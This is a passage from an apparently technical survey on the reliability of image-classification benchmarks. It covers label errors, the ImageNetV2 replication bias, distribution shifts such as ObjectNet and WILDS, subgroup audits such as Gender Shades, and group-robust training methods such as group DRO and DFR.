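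When Guo applied a simplified version of ImageNet-A's selection rule to ImageNet images from the same 200 categories, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24%. This suggests that the people who picked clear pictures for ImageNet-A removed many of the errors. Guo had predicted 60%, based on other selections that kept equally few images. The classifier chose among only 200 categories instead of 1,000, which helped it about equally with correctly labelled and mislabelled images. The rule therefore kept fewer images without selecting more strongly for wrong labels.

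Volkov and colleagues estimated errors in other test sets that use ImageNet's categories. They took images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer and measured how often that answer conflicted with the label. It did so for 13.4% of these images in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, and 4.7% in ReImageNet. If the difference comes from wrong labels, at least 2,861 of the 50,889 drawings are mislabelled. The same method gives at least 433 errors among the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. It assumes that the models make mistakes as often on these two sets as on ReImageNet, which is doubtful for drawings and difficult photographs.

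Adding correct labels to a test set without removing the wrong ones can inflate scores. When Guo added ReImageNet's labels to ImageNet-Hard's accepted answers, the best model's accuracy on the matched images rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but answers that matched wrong original labels still counted as correct. On images with at least one ReImageNet label, counting only those labels raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for correct answers but lost nearly as much for answers that had matched wrong labels.

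Some of the difficult images are correctly labelled. Guo started with the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both ReImageNet and ReaL confirm as showing only the labelled category. Another 36 models, which were not used to select the images, averaged 44% accuracy on them, and the best reached 70%. Guo directed language-model agents that wrote and ran the analysis. The code and data are not yet public, so other researchers cannot repeat the counts.

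## New images of the same categories

New labels change how researchers score a classifier's answers, but the photographs stay the same. For years, researchers chose between classifiers by their accuracy on the same 50,000 validation images, so the best scores might have depended partly on those particular photographs. Researchers can check this by testing the classifiers on new images of the same categories. Some have copied the original collection procedure as closely as they could, while others have deliberately used different rooms, cameras or hospitals.

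### Rebuilding two test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they took images from Tiny Images, the larger collection used for the original dataset, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done before. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for images uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Mechanical Turk workers then selected the images that showed each category, following nearly the same instructions as in the original project. The new test sets have 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and the ImageNet set is known as ImageNetV2.

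Every classifier lost accuracy, as these examples show.

| Test | Classifier | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet, best on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
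| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The winners of the ImageNet contest had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so Recht and colleagues compare the loss to about five years of progress.

The order of the classifiers hardly changed. ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both sets of ImageNet images and AlexNet ranked 64th on both. A straight line predicts the new accuracy from the original one quite well:

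CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

### Why overfitting to the test set is an unlikely cause

Recht and colleagues split the change in error rate into three parts. If L is a classifier's error rate, S and S′ are the original and new test sets, and D and D′ are the sources from which they came, then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

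The last difference comes from which new images happened to enter the test set. With 10,000 images, chance rarely moves a score by more than one percentage point, so it cannot explain a drop of 11 points.

The difference L_S − L_D measures overfitting to the test set. Researchers who try many classifiers and keep the one with the best test score are partly selecting for luck on those images. If someone tests 100 classifiers on 50,000 images, each with a long-run accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best score will typically be about 0.45 percentage points too high. Repeatedly adjusting classifiers based on the test score could add more.

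The slopes in the two formulas are above 1, so later classifiers gained more on the new images than on the original ones. If overfitting explained the drops, it should have affected later classifiers more, because their designers had used the test set for longer. Some of the progress on the original images would then have disappeared on the new ones, giving slopes below 1. Recht and colleagues also readjusted the classifiers' settings and trained them on part of the new test set, but neither accounted for the drop. Their evidence does not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy by about the same amount.

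The remaining term, L_D − L_D′, is a difference between the images themselves. To examine it, Recht and colleagues used each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it as showing its category. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr images. The first matched the selection frequencies of the original validation images, the second required a frequency of at least 0.7, and the third used the ten most frequently selected images per category.

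| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The results usually quoted for ImageNetV2 come from the matched set. The choice of rule for selecting images changed accuracy by about 14 points, even though the researchers had removed incorrect images from all three sets by hand. They concluded that the classifiers struggled with slightly harder images, and that small variations in human annotation had probably made the new images harder.

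### How noisy votes made the new test set harder

The matched set was supposed to contain images as easy as the originals. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching had introduced a bias, even though the workers' votes were not biased towards either set.

An image's true selection frequency is the share of all potential workers who would select it. Recht and colleagues could estimate it only roughly, from about ten votes per image. Suppose every image is either clear, so that 90% of workers would select it, or doubtful, so that 50% would. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out most doubtful images, while the new Flickr candidates included many. The probability of getting exactly eight votes out of ten is 0.194 for a clear image and 0.044 for a doubtful one. The table shows what eight votes then imply about an image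 in each collection.

| | ImageNet | Flickr candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images in the whole collection | 90% | 40% |
| Clear images among those with eight votes | 97.5% | 74.6% |
| Average true frequency of images with eight votes | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Replacing an ImageNet image that has eight votes with a Flickr image that has the same number therefore tends to make the test harder. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times, and only more flips could distinguish it from a rigged coin.

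More votes reduce the bias. In a simple model that Engstrom and colleagues worked out, the selection frequencies in the new test set are a mixture of ImageNet's and those of the unfiltered Flickr images. ImageNet's share of the mixture is

n / (n + α + β)

where n is the number of workers per image and α and β describe how frequencies vary among the Flickr images. If α and β are both 2, ten workers give a mixture that is 71% ImageNet and 29% Flickr. With 40 workers, the Flickr share falls to 9%.

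To test this explanation, the researchers asked 40 new workers about each image, mixing old and new images so that workers could not tell which set each came from. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the earlier experiment, the new images had appeared slightly easier, at 73% against 71%. Better screening of workers probably raised both figures, but it does not explain why the order reversed. The bias also showed up in the original votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

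They then estimated how accurate the classifiers would be if ImageNetV2 had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet, by giving its easier images more weight. Using the 40 votes directly reduced the average gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Some of the bias remained, because even 40 votes give only an estimate of an image's true frequency. The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one vote at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By that last estimate, the selection of images accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

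The remaining gap could come from a real difference between the sources, from overfitting or from further bias in the votes. For example, workers in both projects had accepted the original images, but workers in only one had accepted the new ones. The correction also lowered the slope relating accuracy on the new images to accuracy on the original ones from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. There is still no sign that progress on the original images fails to carry over, but the evidence that later classifiers gain more on the new images is much weaker.

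Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the drop. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images are mislabelled, but the original validation set has many wrong labels too.

The harder images still matter after the correction. Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people, who lost an average of only 0.6 points of multi-label accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while ResNet-50 lost 8.5. Images that untrained workers hesitate over therefore reduce the network's accuracy much more than that of people who know the categories. Engstrom and colleagues explain how more of these images entered the test, but a classifier in use will also have to label them.

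### Other rooms, cameras and hospitals

ImageNetV2 still consists of photographs that people chose to upload to Flickr. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Andrei Barbu and colleagues wanted to break the usual connection between an object and its setting, so they paid people to photograph objects at home and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The collection therefore includes overturned chairs and objects in rooms where they do not normally belong. It has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 images in those shared categories. ObjectNet's licence forbids using the images to tune a model.

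Barbu and colleagues found that classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Ali Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that the classifiers had been given whole scenes. ObjectNet photographs usually show several objects with only one labelled, while ImageNet photographs often show a single isolated object. Borji drew a box around each labelled object and ran classifiers on the boxes alone. Accuracy rose by about 10 points but stayed well below the ImageNet results. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which presents a family of networks trained on larger image collections, also reports a solid improvement from cropping.

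Some of the original drop therefore came from expecting one answer for a crowded scene. But a box also shows the classifier where the object is, so the score on boxes may overstate how well a program would do if it had to find the object itself.

Later models narrowed the gap considerably. In 2022, Google reported that its CoCa model, trained on billions of images with captions or labels, scored 86.3% on ImageNet, 80.7% on ImageNetV2 and 82.7% on ObjectNet. Google had not trained it on ImageNet's own examples for these tests. The ImageNet and ObjectNet scores differ by only 3.6 points, although the two tests use different sets of categories.

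Pang Wei Koh and colleagues assembled WILDS (2021), a collection of ten datasets, to study differences that arise when people put classifiers to use. One of them, iWildCam, tests whether a classifier can identify animals at camera sites absent from its training data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 129,809 training images, 42,791 test images and 182 categories for iWildCam.

Koh and colleagues found that accuracy fell only from 75.7% at familiar cameras to 71.6% at new ones, but the macro F1 score fell from 47.0 to 31.0. For each species, this score combines the share of the classifier's reports of that species that are correct with the share of the species' photographs that the classifier finds. It then averages the results over all species, giving rare ones the same weight as common ones. Accuracy mostly reflects performance on common species, but a biologist looking for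 a rare animal would notice the larger drop in macro F1.

In Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, the classifier has to detect tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue. The 302,436 training patches come from three hospitals and the 85,054 test patches from another. Koh and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 93.2% on patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on those from the new hospital. Accuracy at the new hospital varied by several percentage points between training runs.

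Qizhou Wang and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) to test caption-trained models such as CLIP. They gathered photographs of 45 kinds of animals and separated them by background, for example polar bears on snow and on grass. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of the bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. CLIP models had lost less accuracy than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on several earlier test sets, but on CounterAnimal they lost more.

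This comparison somewhat favours the ImageNet classifiers, because Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds that lowered a CLIP model's accuracy. A collection built around the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers might have given the opposite result. CounterAnimal still shows that a model that performs well under one change in the images may perform badly under another.

### Accuracy on the line

These drops would matter less to someone choosing a classifier if the best one on the benchmark were also the best on other images. To test this, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted 204 ImageNet classifiers, with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images on the horizontal axis and accuracy on a shifted test set on the vertical axis. If the shift had no effect, the points would lie on the diagonal, where the two accuracies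 are equal.

Nearly all the points lie below the diagonal, but they form a narrow rising band. The researchers fitted a line to the 78 classifiers with ordinary ImageNet training, after rescaling the axes to spread out accuracies near 0 and 100%. The line accounted for almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which gave the pattern its name, John Miller and colleagues found similar lines for satellite photographs and iWildCam, but a weaker relationship for Camelyon17.

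Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of a test set's images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If researchers plot Φ⁻¹(accuracy) instead of accuracy, the results on two test sets of different difficulty fall exactly on a line. Suppose the new images are harder by 0.35 on this scale, with the same spread of difficulty. Classifiers that scored 60%, 80% and 90% will now score about 46%, 69% and 82%. Their order is the same, and the best one loses the least. Recht and colleagues do not claim that this is the true explanation, and the model leaves out the possibility that different classifiers find different images difficult.

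The line also provides a fairer measure of robustness than the size of the drop. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of classifier f on the ordinary and shifted images, and β gives the accuracy that the line predicts. With the ImageNet formula above, a classifier that scores 80% on the original images should score 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it scores 70.6%, its effective robustness is 2 points. A new design that raises both accuracies along the line is a better classifier, but it is no better at handling the shift than its ordinary accuracy suggests.

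Most methods intended to make classifiers robust gave no such advantage on natural images, but training on much more data sometimes did. On ImageNetV2, one network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. But a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.23 points below the line, so the amount of data was not enough by itself.

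The good fit supports Freiesleben and Zezulka's view that ImageNet is a better guide to rankings than to absolute accuracy, at least for similar classifiers and the kinds of images tested.

The pattern also depends on how researchers choose the images. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on these photographs, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones. The line bends sharply at ResNet-50 because the images were selected using that classifier's errors.

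### Images on which the line reverses

Many researchers took accuracy on the line as a sign that shortcuts seldom do much harm in practice, because classifiers that owed their higher scores to misleading cues should do worse on new images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging over all the new images can hide this effect. They looked for parts of existing test sets where classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar images have lower accuracy on the new ones.

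They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new images each one got right. Their program, OODSelect, gives every image j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

r(s) + λ (S − Σ s_j)²

Here r(s) is the correlation, across models, between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on the weighted new images. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. The other term keeps the selection close to a chosen size S, with strength λ. The researchers used 60% of the models to select images, another 20% to choose the program's settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations.

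The table shows the largest subsets with a clearly negative reported correlation. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few models with extreme scores cannot determine it.

| New images | All images: correlation / rank correlation | Selected images | Selected images: correlation / rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 0.85 / 0.84 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 / −0.32 |
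| Animals at another camera site | 0.89 / 0.60 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 / −0.54 |
| Tissue from Camelyon17's hospital 4 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 / −0.28 |
| Tissue from Camelyon17's hospital 5 | 0.80 / 0.48 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 / 0.28 |

In the most striking result, on X-rays, both correlations were −0.99 with 30,000 selected images, an almost perfect reversal. At hospital 5, however, the rank correlation stayed positive, so the negative correlation there probably depends on some models with unusual scores. Salaudeen and colleagues write that rank correlations lead to the same conclusions, but this case does not fit. In some test sets, only very small subsets showed a clear reversal. In a collection of sketches, the largest had 250 of 3,929 images.

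Choosing test images after seeing the results can reverse which of two classifiers scores higher. Suppose classifiers A and B are tested on 100 images. Both are right on 75, only A is right on 15, only B is right on 5, and neither is right on 5. A scores 90% and B scores 80%. Removing the 15 images that only A got right leaves 85, on which A scores 88% and B scores 94%. B now leads on a subset containing most of the images, although the example doesn't assume that either classifier relies on a shortcut.

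The tests on held-out models are more persuasive than this example. If the selected images had reflected only quirks of the models used to select them, the reversal should have disappeared in other models. It persisted, though less strongly, when the program selected X-rays using some network designs and the researchers tested entirely different ones. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. Small subsets of the most frequently misclassified images generally gave a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal either.

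These checks show that many models share a pattern of errors, but they do not identify its cause. The X-ray collections also follow different annotation guidelines. A model that learns one collection's guidelines more closely could agree less with labels from another, even if it reads the X-rays well. Salaudeen and colleagues found that certain conditions, including some that affect the lining of the lungs, were more common among the selected X-rays. For most of the other datasets, they lacked the information needed to describe the selected images. They tried using language models to describe these images, but the results were inconsistent.

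Using an optimisation program to select cases is a fair way to find failures that an average conceals, but it cannot measure how often those failures occur in ordinary use, because a hospital also sees patients the program would not select. To know whether the finding affects its patients, the hospital would have to identify a recognisable group among them and test the classifier on that group.

The published abstract by Salaudeen and colleagues says that the positive correlation "can be" a result of pooling different images. Another version says "is often", but the more cautious wording fits the evidence better. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article from MIT EECS, goes further and reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. A correlation of −0.46 on the large X-ray subset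 shows a general tendency and does not by itself mean that the best models became the worst.

### A classifier in Thai clinics

A clinic that wants to know how accurate a classifier will be on its own patients usually lacks reliable labels for their images. Researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence instead, although a classifier can be just as confident when it is wrong. One method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled validation images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those images. It then predicts that accuracy on new images will equal the share above the same threshold. Yu and colleagues compared ten prediction methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Most methods worked well on images with added blur or noise, but they generally failed on natural changes such as a new camera site.

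*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), by Emma Beede and colleagues, describes the use of a Google classifier in clinics in Thailand. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes and sent the pictures to specialists, who took two to ten weeks to reply. The classifier could assess a photograph while the patient was still at the clinic.

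In a 2019 study of more than 25,000 photographs from Thailand's screening programme, the classifier detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the human graders. It correctly cleared 96% of the other cases, compared with 98% for the graders. But the study included only photographs that were good enough to grade.

Beede and colleagues visited 11 clinics, watched the screening and interviewed nurses before and after the system arrived. In the first six months, the clinics submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 21% of them as too poor to assess. Its designers had made it strict to avoid wrong diagnoses. Good photographs require wide pupils and therefore a dark room, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected pictures they thought they could read themselves.

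Under the study's rules, patients whose images were rejected were referred to a specialist, often at another hospital. They could lose a day's work and travel for an examination they might not need. For this reason, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist reviewed the rejected images together with the patients' records before deciding whether to refer them.

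If a classifier detects 97% of cases on gradable images but rejects 21% of all images, it detects only about 77% of all cases, assuming the disease is as common among rejected images as among the others. The difference comes from the rejected images, which the accuracy score leaves out. Cases among them are not necessarily missed, because a person still has to assess those patients.

The internet connection also limited the system, which had to send each photograph to a remote server. No set of test photographs, however varied, would have revealed this problem. Uploads could take more than a minute, so the queue grew. At one clinic, the connection failed for two hours, and the staff screened 100 patients that day instead of the expected 200.

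The classifier performed well on usable pictures. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022). It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists who reviewed the photographs detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. Arthur Brant and colleagues (2025) later checked a sample of patients from the system's much larger deployment in India. The classifier detected more than 95% of severe cases and correctly cleared more than 95% of the other patients.

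## Subgroups hidden by the average

Suppose a classifier is right about 99% of common images but only 40% of a rare kind that makes up 2% of the test set. Its average accuracy is

0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 40% = 97.8%

In a test set of 10,000 images, a classifier makes 98 errors on the 9,800 common images and 120 on the 200 rare ones. More than half of its errors fall on 2% of the images, but readers can't tell this from its average error rate.

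To find such failures, researchers divide the test images into groups and measure accuracy in each. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these figures, which is 40% in the example:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g ÷ images in g)

A group usually combines a label with some other attribute, such as cows on sand.

The worst group's measured accuracy is uncertain when the group is small. If a classifier gets 80 of 200 images right, its long-run accuracy on such images could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 47%. If it gets 8 of 20 right, the range is 22% to 61%. The lowest score among many groups also tends to be too low, because some groups score below their true accuracy by chance. If 20 groups of 100 images each have a true accuracy of 90%, the worst group will typically score about 84%.

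*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on nine datasets. On one of them, NICO++, three methods had a worst-group accuracy of exactly 33.3% in every run, and another had exactly 50.0%. Such round fractions suggest that the worst groups contain only a few images, so classifying one image differently could change the result considerably.

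### Faces, household objects and chest X-rays

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by gender and by lighter or darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, tested newer versions of the same services and added two more.

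| Service | Overall accuracy, first audit | Error on lighter-skinned men, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

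The photographs included 271 darker-skinned women, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for gaps of this size. All three companies in the first audit had reduced their errors by the second, while the two companies added in the second had error rates similar to those found in the first. This suggests the companies could have closed much of the gap earlier if they had measured it. But both audits used the same photographs, so the improvement may be smaller on photographs of other people.

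Official portraits are also easier to classify than most photographs. In 2025 Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony published FHIBE in *Nature*, a collection of 10,318 more varied photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people photographed consented to this use and reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry. Some of the models the researchers tested were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A gap in accuracy between groups may therefore be caused by an attribute other than the one used to define the groups.

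Audits of object recognition often use Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, each labelled with the household's income. According to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), these incomes range from about $27 to $19,671 a month, adjusted for local prices. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), Terrance DeVries and colleagues tested six recognition systems on the collection. All six did worse on objects from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to objects that look different, such as different kinds of dish soap, and to unfamiliar settings, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom.

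Megan Richards and colleagues compared nearly 100 models in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) and found that accuracy differed by 7 to 20% between world regions. The gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Average accuracy had risen, but it had risen more in regions where models already did well.

The groups in these audits come from recorded information about people and homes, but some important groups are not recorded. For example, doctors often treat pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air around the lung, with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) that most of the pneumothorax X-rays in their test showed such a drain. Patients with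 a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so patients without a drain are the ones who most need a correct diagnosis.

The classifier scored 0.87 overall on the ranking measure that Zech and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The dataset's labels did not mention drains, so the researchers had to look for them in the images. They call the problem hidden stratification.

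### Birds on the wrong background

To test ways of closing a gap that an audit reveals, researchers need data in which they control the groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) popularised a dataset for this purpose called Waterbirds. It combines bird photographs from one collection with backgrounds from another, and the classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, while in the test set each kind is split equally between land and water.

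| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |

Classifiers trained in the ordinary way tend to rely on the background, as they do with cows on grass. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and obtained an average accuracy of 90.7% but a worst-group accuracy of 64.9%.

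Average accuracy depends on how common each group is. Suppose a classifier scores 99%, 90%, 65% and 96% on the four groups, in the order of the table. Its average is 91.4% if the groups are weighted by their share of the test set, but 97.6% if they are weighted by their share of the training set, where only 1.2% of the images show waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is 65% with either weighting. Studies differ in which average they report.

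The details of ordinary training also matter. In experiments by To and colleagues, training longer and with more varied crops of each image raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 77.9% on Waterbirds and from 41.7% to 75.6% on a collection of chest X-rays. A new method can therefore look impressive merely because its developers compared it with a poorly trained network.

### Training for the worst group

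Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, and 56 waterbirds on land have little influence on that average. Sagawa and colleagues proposed minimising the loss of whichever group currently has the highest one. Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), has the objective

min over θ of max over g of E_g[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ is the loss on an image x with label y, and E_g is the average over group g.

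The program gives each group an importance. At each training step, it multiplies each group's importance by exp(η × loss), where η sets how fast the importances change, then rescales the importances so they add up to 1. Suppose two groups start at 0.5 each and have losses of 0.1 and 1.5. With η = 1, their importances become 0.20 and 0.80, so the next change to the network is aimed mostly at reducing the second group's loss.

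Group DRO fails if the network is large enough to memorise its training set. The network then has almost no loss on any training group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so there is no worst group left to improve. But it may still misclassify new waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with either much stronger penalties on large weights or early stopping. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one text task.

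Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson took a simpler approach in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network and trains the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. The method works if the network has already learned features of the bird but its last layer gives too much weight to the background. The background no longer predicts the label in the balanced set, so using it does little to reduce the new layer's training error.

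The table compares the results of Liu and colleagues with those that Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) report in *SAGE*.

| Method | Liu and colleagues: worst group | Liu and colleagues: average | Luo and colleagues: worst group | Luo and colleagues: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 90.7% | 73.2% | 90.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 93.2% | 89.9% | 92.0% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 93.6% | 92.9% | 93.3% |

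For comparison, Liu and colleagues removed the backgrounds and trained a network in the ordinary way on the birds alone. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%, lower than that of either group method. They suspect that researchers have tuned some methods too closely to this benchmark. The gap may instead come from an imbalance in the training data. Fewer than a quarter of the training birds are waterbirds, so a network trained in the ordinary way may favour landbirds even without backgrounds, while both group methods also correct that imbalance.

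Both methods need people to label the groups. For group DRO, somebody has to record the background of every training image. DFR needs this only for the small balanced set, so it takes much less labelling. But somebody must first suspect that the background matters, and recording backgrounds would not have helped with the chest drains.

Neither method did well when a group was missing from training. In a version of Waterbirds where every training bird stands on its matching background, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 56.5% and DFR's was 48.2%, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training. The labels "water" and "land" would fit these training images as well as "waterbird" and "landbird" do. Liu and colleagues supplied the missing information by using a CLIP model to locate the region of each image that matches the word "bird" and training their network to rely on it. This raised worst-group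 accuracy to 79.7%.

### Guessing the groups from mistakes

If nobody has labelled the groups, a program can try to infer them. One approach, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains a network briefly, collects the training images it gets wrong, and then trains a second network with more weight on those images. If the first network relies on the background, its mistakes should mostly be birds shown outside their usual habitat.

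Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, worked out how well this should succeed. Let ρ be the share of training images in which the background matches the bird, and suppose the first network answers according to the background except in a share ε of cases. The share of mismatched images among its mistakes is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) ]

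With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, mismatched images make up 0.049 / 0.068, or 72%, of the first network's mistakes, about 14 times their 5% share of the training set. If the network had learned to recognise the birds, its mistakes would be much less useful for identifying the groups.

Luo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% for JTT on Waterbirds, close to that of group DRO. But researchers usually choose JTT's settings, such as how long to train the first network, by worst-group accuracy on validation images with known groups. On CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare, JTT scored 81.1% on the worst group when the validation images had group labels. Without those labels it scored 40.6%, slightly below ordinary training, although its average accuracy was 88.0% in both cases.

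Some newer methods use no group labels. Luo and colleagues' method clusters similar training images, generates artificial images to fill the small clusters, and retrains the last layer on a balanced artificial set. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. Garg and colleagues built a classifier with separate branches for images that are easy or hard for it to classify. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, and its hard branch for waterbirds received 74.4% of the waterbirds pictured on land.

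To and colleagues replaced the last layer with 15 classifiers trained to rely on different features. Their method reached 94.1% on Waterbirds with or without group labels, but on CelebA group labels raised its result from 84.6% to 90.3%.

Automatic grouping is easier on these benchmarks because one obvious cue divides the images. It often failed in the harder tests by Delzer and Bender. A network's mistakes also include images with wrong labels, and giving those more weight trains the network on those errors. Searching for clusters in a network's features can also miss some failures caused by differences in image acquisition, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so its features may contain little trace of those differences.

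### Larger models and larger training sets

Much of this work would be unnecessary if larger models had no weak subgroups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public CLIP-type models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights, for average accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars.

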